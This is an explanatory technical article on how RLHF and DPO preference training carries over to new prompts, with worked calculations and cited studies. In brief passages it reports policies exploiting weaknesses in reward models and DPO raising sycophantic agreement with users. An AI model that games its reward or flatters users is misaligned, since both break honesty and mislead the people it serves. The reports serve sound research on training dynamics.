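# How preference-based training generalizes to new prompts in language models, and what limits it

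## What preference training does and how its reach is measured

Preference-based training shapes the answers of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark the better answer in each pair, and train the model to favour answers like it. *RRC* (2026) trained its reward models on HelpSteer3, a public set of 40,500 labelled comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same set and added votes from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Users will ask far more questions than such datasets contain, so developers depend on the training to change the model's answers to prompts that no annotator saw.

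A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one preferred and one dispreferred. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One response gives instructions to blot the stain, rinse it with cold water, work in dish soap and keep the shirt out of the dryer until the mark is gone. The other begins with "Great question!", followed by remarks that wine stains can be frustrating and that several methods exist. An annotator prefers the specific answer to the vague one.

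That label is a single bit, so it doesn't record why the annotator preferred the response. The annotator may have liked the cold water, the lack of flattery, or the instruction coming first. A model trained on the pair could learn a fact about wine, a habit of starting with the instruction, or a tendency to avoid exclamation marks. All of these produce the same behaviour on this prompt and differ only on other prompts.

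To turn such labels into something a computer can optimize, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the specific answer has a reward of 2 and the vague answer a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that annotators will choose the specific answer about 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, so a comparison determines only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Where people disagree this much, even a perfect reward function would contradict about 27% of the labels.

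### RLHF: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to train a model on preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it in three phases.

Preference training with a reward model begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the language model learns to imitate good responses. Developers then sample pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model, have people mark which response in each pair they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to score responses. The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Its loss on a pair is −log σ(preferred score − dispreferred score), which shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's.

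In the last phase the language model, now called the policy, writes fresh responses to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. The full objective is

maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before this phase. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. In practice, each response's reward is reduced by β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. At β = 0.1, a response that is e⁵ (about 150) times more probable under the policy than under the reference model gets a penalty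 of 0.5.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, on roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### DPO: the policy as its own reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The derivation rests on an exact solution. For any reward function, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective is

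π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each response keeps its probability under the reference model, π_ref, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive, and Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it. Solving the equation for the reward gives

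r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The Z(x) term is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward: β times the log of a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Putting implicit rewards into the reward model's loss yields the DPO loss:

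loss = −log σ(implicit reward of preferred response − implicit reward of dispreferred response)

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Here is the calculation for the wine pair, with β = 0.1 and invented but plausible log-probabilities. The log-probabilities are large negative numbers because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (words or word fragments).

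| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific (preferred) | −60 | −58 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Vague (dispreferred) | −50 | −56 | −6 | −0.6 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.6) = 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. When training began, the policy was identical to the reference model, so the margin was zero and the loss was −log 0.5, or about 0.69. DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−margin), so this pair's weight has dropped from 0.50 to 0.31.

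The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still gives the vague answer about seven times the probability of the specific one (e² ≈ 7.4), because the reference model favoured the vague answer so heavily. The loss would be the same if the log-probabilities had moved to −62 and −60, making both responses less probable than before. Lambert's textbook lists this as a core issue with DPO.

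In theory, the two approaches lead to the same result. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent every reward function that matters for the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. With a finite set of training pairs, however, an explicit reward model and an implicit one may rank new pairs with different accuracy. The training data also differs. The policy in RLHF learns from responses it has just generated (on-policy data), whereas standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, often generated by other models (off-policy data). Gaikwad (2025) makes a similar distinction in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, where ten of the 33 methods analysed, including DPO, reduce to the same objective on the margin. PPO-based RLHF falls outside this scheme because it weights each sampled response by its own score, so its policy update doesn't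 use pairs or margins.

Many preference pairs today involve no human judgement. The developers of Olmo 3, a fully open model, built 125,000 of their roughly 260,000 DPO pairs by taking the preferred response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the dispreferred one from a model with 0.6 billion, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Because the label depends on which model wrote the response, the policy can learn any difference between the large model's writing and the small one's, whether or not the developers wanted it to.

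### Its place in 2026

Preference training no longer dominates post-training. The use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has also grown. In RLVR, the model attempts a task and a program checks the result, such as whether a sum is correct or software passes its tests. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026. Lambert describes the large runs behind this growth as training agents across about a million task environments.

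However, no program can check whether advice about a wine stain is helpful and well put. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) attributes the continued reliance on human feedback to the difficulty of building reliable checkers for many realistic language tasks.

Recipes differ in how they combine preference training with RLVR. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) puts RLHF last, to improve instruction-following and general interaction quality. Its successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), runs RLHF and RLVR together, then trains a separate "alignment teacher" mainly by RLHF. The final model learns to match that teacher's word choices on 20% of the prompts in one round of training and 30% in the next. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) extends DPO to checkable tasks,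 using pairs of answers about images labelled by whether each answer was correct.

Some developers hardly use preference data. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) trained a 375-billion-parameter flagship model with reinforcement learning on tasks scored by verifiers, merged the resulting specialist models, and finished with SFT. The team used preference pairs only in a brief stage for two of its small models, to stop them from falling into repetitive loops.

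### Four ways a case can be new

"Generalizing to new prompts" covers several different demands, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

The mildest change is a new prompt of the same kind. For example, a user asks about coffee on a tablecloth, and almost everything in the wine pair still applies. Developers test for this by holding back a random part of their preference data.

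Only more abstract features of a response, such as getting to the instruction quickly, can carry over to a new domain or language. The cold water and dish soap are irrelevant if the user wants help with a tax form, and the words for them change if the user asks about the stain in Hindi.

New prompts can also express familiar content in different words. The prompt "wine ALL over my white shirt, party in an hour, help" requires the same knowledge and nearly the same answer as the training prompt, but shares few of its words. A policy whose good behaviour depended on tidy phrasing would fail here, even though its training covered the subject.

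As training changes the policy, it starts to write answers unlike any in the preference pairs, even to prompts it has seen before. For example, if the reward model has learned to score specific answers highly, the policy may drift towards answers full of precise but invented chemistry, which no annotator ever compared with anything. Training has then created a distribution shift, because the reward model must score responses that differ from those it learned from. Rafailov and colleagues write that one purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty does not fully solve the problem, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly a smaller or less capable one. The developers responded by building a new reward model on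 Ultra itself, and they write that reward models able to reason reduce the problem but leave substantial failures.

DPO has no reward model to exploit in this way, but it can still shift probability onto responses that appear in none of its preference pairs. Standard DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training, so the procedure would not reveal this shift.

### Four measures

Ranking accuracy by reward is the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher explicit or implicit reward. Random guessing gives 50%. A high score does not show whether the policy will ever write anything like the preferred response.

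Ranking accuracy by the policy's own probability is the share of pairs in which the policy is more likely to produce the preferred response than the other one, without using a reference model. The worked example is ranked correctly by implicit reward but not by this measure. Even a perfect score doesn't show how often the policy would produce either response, since any particular long response is extremely unlikely. A log-probability of −58, for example, means less than one chance in 10²⁵.

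The reward model's ranking can differ widely from the policy's. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained small models on 1,000 pairs in which harmful medical advice counted as the better answer, then tested them on other subjects. The reward model scored the harmful response higher in 97% of legal pairs. A policy trained by DPO on the same data gave the harmful response the higher length-adjusted probability in 70%, up from 15% before training. On relationship advice, the policy's figure was higher, at 79% compared with 55% for the reward model. When the researchers repeated the work with a different starting model, every policy favoured the harmful response in fewer than half the pairs on every subject, so the reward model's figures alone would have been a very poor guide to the policies.

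Win rate is measured on new responses rather than fixed ones. The model writes an answer, and a human or machine judge compares it with a competitor's. NVIDIA's internal chat test uses 3,713 prompts and compares each answer with one from an earlier human-judged contest. The judging model sees each pair in both orders, and the score is corrected for length. Nemotron 3.5 Super won 52.7% of these comparisons, and the older, larger Nemotron 3 Ultra won 34.3%. Human votes on Arena did not show such a large gap. The two models were about level when ratings were adjusted for style, at 1420 and 1426 points. Ultra led by 32 points without adjustment, and Super led by 55 when ratings were adjusted for factuality, though Super's ratings were preliminary. A good win rate doesn't show which quality of the answers won the comparisons, or whether another judge would have cared about it.

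The simplest measure is the rate of a behaviour, which researchers find by collecting freely written answers and counting how many show a given trait. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* did this for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and found that sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed elevated through RLVR. The rate doesn't measure behaviours that nobody counted, but researchers can compare it directly with the base frequency, the rate before preference training. For example, if 40% of answers about stains opened with "Great question!" before training and 5% do afterwards, the two rates show the size of the drop, which a margin cannot show.

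## Does the margin ignore how common responses are? The mathematics

Raising the margin does little to control how common responses are, though it does not erase their base frequencies. A policy that solved the preference-training objective exactly would keep each response's base frequency as a multiplier. Real training uses a finite set of pairs, and the DPO loss on a pair depends only on how much the probabilities of its two responses have changed relative to each other. The loss can therefore fall even if both responses become rarer or the dispreferred one remains more common. The worked percentages below are illustrative unless they come from a named paper.

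### The ideal policy multiplies base frequencies

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with response A 1% of the time, response B 4% of the time, and something else the remaining 95% of the time. Annotators prefer A to B in three out of four comparisons, so under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward exceeds B's by log 3, or about 1.10. Let all other responses have the same reward as B, and set β to 1.

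In the ideal policy, the factor exp(reward/β) triples A's weight relative to all the other responses. After rescaling, A has a probability of 2.94%, B has 3.92% and the rest together have 93.14%. The preferred response, A, is almost three times as common as before, but the policy still produces the dispreferred response, B, more often.

Nothing has gone wrong here. At β = 1 a three-to-one preference is simply too weak to overturn a four-to-one habit. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write the general rule as a ratio:

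π_opt(A) / π_opt(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

where α is the share of annotators who prefer A. Because β sits in the exponent, it matters enormously. At β = 0.1 the factor of 3 becomes 3¹⁰, about 59,000, and the ideal policy writes A 99.8% of the time. Put another way, A draws level with B at β = 1 only if 80% of annotators prefer it, whereas at β = 0.1 a share of 53.5% is enough.

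The formula also assumes that training has access to the true α. Most preference datasets record one label per pair, so the data don't show that a quarter of annotators would have disagreed. If a flexible model fits that single label as if it were certain, α equals 1 and the ratio has no upper limit, whatever the value of β. Only practical limits on training, such as stopping early, then keep B's probability from falling to zero.

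### The loss leaves the overall level free

As in the wine example, both responses can become rarer without changing the DPO loss. The table compares two policies with the same reference model.

| | A (preferred) | B (dispreferred) | All other responses | Margin at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 4% | 95% | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 2.94% | 3.92% | 93.14% | 1.10 |
| Policy 2 | 0.294% | 0.392% | 99.31% | 1.10 |

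Policy 1 is the ideal policy from before. Policy 2 gives both responses a tenth of the probability that Policy 1 gives them. The margins are equal, so the losses are equal. The loss is 0.288 on a label that favours A, and it averages 0.562 over labels that favour A three times in four. No policy can get an average loss below 0.562 on this pair. Yet under Policy 2 the preferred response is less than a third as common as it was before training. That may be harmless if the other 99.31% of the probability goes to good answers. If some goes to answers worse than both A and B, Policy 2 may be much worse than Policy 1, but the loss on this pair has no term that would reflect the difference.

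Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, use the term likelihood underdetermination for the fact that adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged. They cite repeated reports that both probabilities fall in real DPO runs, and suggest why they fall rather than rise. A fine-tuned model initially gives both responses far more probability than meaningless text, so any forgetting during training will tend to lower both probabilities. Once the margin is large, the loss supplies almost no gradient to raise them again.

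They explain where the freedom comes from by rewriting the DPO loss, averaged over every pair of responses that could be sampled, as a sum of two terms. The first, the optimizer, raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how often the response would beat a randomly drawn rival, minus one half. The second, the regularizer, uses no preference labels and reaches zero only when the policy equals the reference model. So the loss over all possible pairs does fix the level.

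Standard DPO, however, estimates the regularizer from the labelled pairs alone, where it again depends only on relative movement. When Guo and colleagues restore the full regularizer, any optimal policy must multiply the probability of every unlabelled response by the same factor, C. It must multiply the probability of a labelled response by more than C if the response has a positive score, and by less than C if the score is negative. Policy 2 breaks this rule because it multiplies the probability of each unlabelled response by 1.045 and that of the preferred response by only 0.294.

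Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so their method, PRO, groups the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response" whose probability is one minus that of the labelled responses. This adds almost no computation, but it limits what PRO can fix. For long answers, the labelled pair accounts for a vanishing share of what the model might write, and the hyper response covers practically everything else. PRO then keeps the preferred response from falling below its base frequency, which is useful, but it doesn't determine which of the unlabelled answers become more or less likely, and those are the answers users will see.

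### When a lower loss leaves the order unchanged

The same arithmetic shows how low the loss must be for the policy's own probabilities to rank a pair correctly. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens if and only if the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc), where c is the log of the ratio of the dispreferred response's reference probability to the preferred response's.

If the reference model makes the dispreferred response 100 times likelier and β is 0.1, then βc is 0.46 and the threshold is 0.489. The loss starts at 0.693, so it can fall by nearly 30% while the policy still puts more probability on the answer that annotators rejected. In the wine example, where the reference model favoured the vague answer by a factor of about 22,000, the threshold is 0.313, and the loss had only fallen to 0.37. Long responses can differ much more in log-probability, and a gap of 50 puts the threshold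 at 0.007. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that the pairs that were hard to learn were substantially longer than the easy ones.

Chen and colleagues found that, across common preference datasets, preference-tuned models gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. On AlpacaFarm, four of the models ranked 40–42% of pairs correctly, while a perfectly optimized policy would have had a median accuracy of 93–99% over a range of values of β. The models tested, including Llama 2, Gemma 7B and Zephyr, are from an earlier generation, so these figures don't describe current assistants.

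Part of that shortfall comes from length, because a longer response has a lower total probability and annotators often prefer the longer one. Dividing log-probabilities by length raised the four models' figures to 53–54%. But no model samples its answers from a length-adjusted distribution, so it isn't clear how the adjusted figures relate to behaviour.

Their training runs are harder to dismiss. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B by DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, three times each, and tracked a sample of the training pairs. For Pythia, by the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the growth in the margin came from pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only well after the model had begun to overfit. The ideal policy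 would have corrected most of the wrongly ranked pairs, so training stopped far short of it.

One way to address this is to drop the reference model. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) observe in *DPL* that methods such as ORPO and SimPO in effect assume a uniform reference, which gives every response the same probability. Base frequencies then drop out of the loss and affect only where training starts. In the simplest version, without length correction, a loss below 0.693 guarantees that the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. For A and B at β = 1, the margin starts at −1.39 instead of zero, so training works against the four-to-one imbalance from the first step.

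That is an improvement only if ranking responses correctly is desirable. Chen and colleagues also measured win rate, using GPT-4 to judge 500 answers to training prompts. Early in DPO training, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The two measures also agreed better in runs where the reference model had more influence on the loss. The researchers speculate that overturning the base frequencies of particular responses may have reduced the model's ability to write well.

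### Recognizing good answers without producing them

A model can be far better at ranking answers than at writing them. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks where each answer is either correct or incorrect. It proves that an implicit reward model can give every correct answer a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one, even though the policy's total probability of answering correctly has grown by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

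The construction starts with the reference model, multiplies the probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β), leaves the incorrect ones unchanged, and rescales. Every correct answer then has an implicit reward exactly δ above every incorrect one, so ranking accuracy by reward is 100% on any set of pairs. But because rescaling can only reduce the multiplier, correct answers become at most exp(δ/β) times more likely, which is about 22,000 times when δ = 1 and β = 0.1. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy finds one about once in 45 million, so for practical purposes it still can't do the task.

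This shows only what is possible, so Razin and colleagues tested whether training actually produces that outcome. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking whether a proposed route is such a cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. Each prompt described a graph with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The preferred response listed the vertices in an order that formed one, and the dispreferred response in an order that did not.

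After training on these pairs, the implicit reward of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model built from the same network. But the policy that defines the implicit reward generated no correct cycles for either the test graphs or the training graphs.

The experiment is small and artificial, and Razin and colleagues ran it mainly to rule out one explanation for why implicit reward models often rank responses less accurately than explicit ones, which they attribute instead to reliance on particular tokens. But it bears directly on base frequencies, because the preferred responses started out extremely improbable and stayed too improbable to appear, even though training separated them almost perfectly from the dispreferred ones.

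### Why win rate depends on frequencies and the DPO loss does not

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), two of Chen's co-authors, ask in *Preference learning made easy* which measures of a model account for both what annotators prefer and how often the model writes each response. They state this requirement as two conditions.

Preference-consistency applies when there is one prompt, the model always gives the same response, and its competitor always gives another. The model's score must then rise with the probability that annotators prefer its response. Prevalence-consistency covers mixtures. If a policy behaves like model A on 70% of draws and like model B on the other 30%, its score must be 70% of A's score plus 30% of B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of competitors.

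Only one family of measures meets these conditions. Any policy over a discrete set of responses is a mixture of policies that each give one fixed response, and the prompts and the competitor can be split up in the same way. The mixture rule therefore reduces the evaluation to cases with one prompt, one response and one competing response. In each case, preference-consistency requires the score to be an increasing function of the preference probability. Summing these scores, weighted by how often each case occurs, gives the win rate, up to the choice of that function. Ranking accuracy does not meet the conditions because it weights pairs by their presence in a dataset, and the model might almost never write those responses.

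Average reward passes if the Bradley–Terry model holds, because it is then a win rate with preference probabilities converted to log-odds. RLHF without its KL penalty therefore counts as optimizing win rate directly. With the penalty, any improvement in the objective must bring either a higher win rate or a smaller departure from the reference model.

The proof relies mostly on the mixture condition, which developers need not accept. A developer who worries mainly about the worst answer in ten thousand, or who wants a variety of answers to the same prompt, will not want a measure that simply averages. For these purposes, there is no special reason to prefer win rate. Zhang and Ranganath's result is best read as showing what follows from preference data alone, without further values.

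DPO lacks the corresponding guarantee, for two separate reasons. The more obvious one is that its dataset is fixed. If a reference model writes only two responses, both acceptable, and the training pairs are sampled from it, a policy can rank those two better than before while moving most of its probability to a third response that nearly everyone dislikes. Its loss then improves even though its win rate collapses. Policy 2 in the earlier table could do this with its extra six percentage points.

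Fresh samples from the policy remove that problem, but another remains. The DPO loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict annotators' choices, and a policy can improve on this measure while generating worse responses. Zhang and Ranganath show this with an example of three responses, in which annotators prefer *a* to *b* 90% of the time and *b* to *c* 60% of the time.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | DPO loss on fresh pairs | Win rate against starting model | KL from starting model |
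|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.69 | 50% | 0 |
| Policy P | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.59 | 69% | 0.87 |
| Policy Q | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.64 | 70% | 0.86 |

P has the lower loss, but it wins less often and is further from the starting model. It writes the worst response a third of the time. The differences are tiny, but they are enough for a counterexample. The paper gives a more extreme one, in which one policy gives the three responses probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% and another gives them 80%, 0.1% and 19.9%. The figures printed for that case (losses of 0.51 and 0.78, win rates of 54% and 67%) do not follow from these probabilities. At β = 1, the correct losses are about 0.69 and 0.86, and the win rates are about 51% and 78%. The policy with the lower loss still wins less often, and the gap in win rate is wider than the paper reports.

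This supports choosing between saved versions of a DPO-trained model by win rate instead of validation loss, but it doesn't show that RLHF works better. When Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B on two preference datasets, RLHF fell well short of the win rates that theory predicted. A smaller β should have raised the win rate steadily, but on the helpfulness and harmlessness data the win rate over the starting model was 55%, 69%, 64% and 70% at β = 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Replacing the learned reward with the judge that had labelled the data lowered the win rate in most of these settings. Training loss predicted win rate better than any choice about the objective did, so the bottleneck was apparently the difficulty of optimization.

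The same paper gives a bound for the simplest way to use preference pairs, which is to imitate the preferred responses and discard the others. If both responses in each pair come from the starting model, perfect imitation multiplies a response's original frequency by twice its average probability of being preferred to another sample. That probability can't exceed one, so the frequency can at most double. A response that starts at 1% and that annotators always prefer ends at 2% or less, and further gains require another round of sampling or a stricter filter.

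### Base frequencies inside the learned reward

So far we have treated the rewards as fixed and considered only their effect on the policy. But the rewards are inferred from preference pairs during training, and how common the responses are affects that step too.

Suppose a reward model scores responses on a single feature that each response either has or lacks, such as opening with a joke, and gives that feature a weight w. Pairs in which both responses have a joke, or neither does, don't affect the best-fitting w. That value is the log of a ratio: the number of pairs where only the preferred response has a joke, divided by the number where only the dispreferred response does.

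If jokes occur independently in the two responses, at 6% among preferred responses and 2% among dispreferred ones, then only the preferred response has a joke in 0.06 × 0.98 = 5.88% of pairs, and only the dispreferred response has one in 0.02 × 0.94 = 1.88%. The ratio is 3.13, so the weight w is ln 3.13 = 1.14. Bulleted lists appear in 92% of preferred and 88% of dispreferred responses, which is also a gap of four points, but the ratio is only 1.57 and the weight 0.45. In both cases the weight is the log odds ratio between the two rates. The same gap therefore gives a larger weight when both rates are near 0% or near 100%, and a feature at 98% against 94% would get the same 1.14 as the joke.

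This is a special case of a general result that *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) builds on. When preferred and dispreferred responses to a prompt are independent draws, the reward that best fits the Bradley–Terry model is the log of the ratio of a response's frequency among preferred responses to its frequency among dispreferred ones, plus a constant. The margin therefore depends on response frequencies in the data, which need not match the policy's own.

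What does a weight of 1.14 do to a policy that opened 4% of its answers with a joke before training? The ideal solution multiplies the odds of a joke by exp(1.14/β):

| Base frequency of jokes | Ideal frequency at β = 1 | Ideal frequency at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11.5% | 99.97% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 98.9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 8% |

At β = 1, a rare habit stays fairly rare. At β = 0.1, the base frequency is still in the formula but hardly affects the result unless the feature was almost unknown. A modest difference in the data, 6% against 2%, would then be enough to put a joke at the top of nearly every answer. The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that jokes are unrelated to anything else the reward model scores highly. Real runs satisfy neither assumption, but the calculation still shows that a smaller β tends to make a favored feature more common.

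Best-of-N sampling is another way that response frequencies can affect the reward. In this common method, a model writes N candidate responses, a judge picks the best, and another candidate serves as the dispreferred response. Pukdee and colleagues first analyse a simpler version, where the dispreferred response is a separate random draw. The fitted reward ranks responses as the judge does, but the margin between two responses depends on how many others fall between them in quality. If each response is rare, the margin is approximately (N − 1) times the log of the ratio of the two responses' percentile ranks.

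With N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile gets a margin of about 1.2 over one at the 60th. If the developers switch to a sampling model that rarely writes responses of intermediate quality, the same two responses might stand at the 90th and 80th percentiles. The margin would then shrink to about 0.35, even though the responses and the judge's opinion of them haven't changed. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend the "between-mass principle", which is to sample from a model that often writes responses lying between the ones a reward model will later have to tell apart.

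In DPO, if the reference model also supplied the samples and β is 1, the base frequencies in the formula cancel, and the ideal policy is exactly the best-of-N distribution. A single response from this policy has the same distribution as the one a judge picks as the best of N responses from the reference model. When both responses in a pair come from the same batch of candidates, as is usual, these formulas hold only approximately, and the approximation improves as N grows.

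The score in Guo and colleagues' rewritten loss depends on the sampling distribution in much the same way. It resembles the Borda count in voting, which ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat across all ballots, so it can change when weak rivals are added. Suppose annotators prefer a response to concise rivals 90% of the time and to detailed rivals 40% of the time. If 80% of the sampled rivals are concise, the response's score is +0.30, and the optimizer term pushes its probability up. If 80% are detailed, the score is zero and the term has no such effect. When preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, the regularizer compensates for this, and the ideal margins don't depend on the mix of rivals. But human preferences may well fit the model badly, in which case the mix affects what the policy learns to favour.

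### On-policy training favours what the model already does

The policy's base frequencies affect it most directly when it learns from its own samples. We can see the contrast with DPO in a toy policy that has one adjustable number, or logit, for each whole response. Raising a response's logit makes that response more probable.

A DPO step on the pair (A, B) raises A's logit and lowers B's by an amount proportional to β × σ(−margin). At the start of training with β = 1, this factor is 0.5 whether the policy writes A half the time or once in a million attempts.

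A policy-gradient step, the basis of PPO and related algorithms, changes A's logit in proportion to A's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. If the policy writes A half the time, this product is 0.25. At 1% it is about 0.01, and at one in a million it is about a millionth. Rare responses get small updates because the algorithm can reinforce only what it samples. With 64 samples per prompt, a 1% response appears at least once in about 47% of batches, and a one-in-a-million response appears in fewer than one batch in 15,000.

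Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a similarly simplified model to illustrate what it calls "rich-get-richer dynamics", among other ideas. Geodesic is interested in the state of a model just before heavy reinforcement learning because it thinks the tendencies the model already has from pretraining and early fine-tuning affect which ones the later training amplifies.

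Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 and written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more formal treatment. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines. The framework uses the rate at which a model shows a trait, which a margin leaves out. Apollo Research hopes that measuring these pressures will let developers remove the cause of a bad trait instead of suppressing its symptoms.

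Those rates matter because they affect how strongly training pushes on a trait. In the toy policy, one logit controls the probability p that an answer has the trait. The push on that logit is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it. For the same difference in reward, the push on a trait at 50% is about six times as strong as on one at 4%, and 250 times as strong as on one at 0.1%.

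The shared theory of RLHF and DPO tends to merge the question of which policy is ideal with the question of whether training reaches it. Given the same rewards, both methods have the same ideal policy. At β = 0.1, that policy would raise a one-in-a-million response with a reward advantage of log 3 to between 5% and 6% of all answers. An on-policy run that never samples the response has no direct way to raise its probability to that level. It could still do so indirectly, because a language model has no separate logit for each response, and training on one answer changes the probability of many others.

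## How one comparison changes answers to other prompts: theory

A language model uses the same parameters to answer a question about a wine stain and a question about a tax form. A training step on a pair of answers to the wine-stain question changes those parameters, so it also changes the probabilities of answers to the tax question. The change may be tiny and may go in either direction. For a small enough step, we can use calculus to approximate its size.

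### The gradient-similarity formula

Take a pair with prompt x, preferred response y⁺, dispreferred response y⁻ and margin m. One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss, with step size η, changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = η × β × σ(−m) × [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

Each ∇log π is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast that response's log-probability would rise if the parameter increased. The reference model never changes, so it affects the step only through the error weight σ(−m).

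Now take any answer y′ to any other prompt x′. To first order, its log-probability changes by the inner product of Δθ with its own gradient:

Δlog π(y′|x′) ≈ η × β × σ(−m) × [S(y′, y⁺) − S(y′, y⁻)]

The similarity S of two answers is the inner product of their log-probability gradients, each computed with that answer's own prompt. An answer becomes more likely if it is more similar to the preferred response than to the dispreferred one.

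*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives a token-by-token version of this formula. It introduces the idea with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Training the network on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for pictures of a 9, because the two digits produce similar gradients in the network. The training barely affects predictions for digits with dissimilar gradients. Pictures with similar gradients need not look similar to a person.

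As an invented example, suppose only three of a gradient's billions of components matter: stain-removal content, opening with an instruction, and opening with praise for the question. The specific wine answer has the gradient (3, 1, 0) and the vague one has (3, 0, 1). On the tax question, the policy opens with an instruction 20% of the time and with praise the other 80%.

| Answer to another prompt | Gradient | Similarity to specific answer | Similarity to vague answer | Difference |
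|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee stain, neither opening | (2, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Tax form, instruction first | (0, 0.8, −0.8) | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Tax form, praise first | (0, −0.2, 0.2) | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The coffee answer is by far the most similar to both wine answers, but its probability doesn't change because the content it shares with them cancels. Only the difference between the two wine answers carries over, and it affects even the tax answer, which has nothing to do with laundry. With η = 1, β = 0.1 and an error weight of 0.5, the probability of the instruction-first tax answer rises from 20% to about 21.6%.

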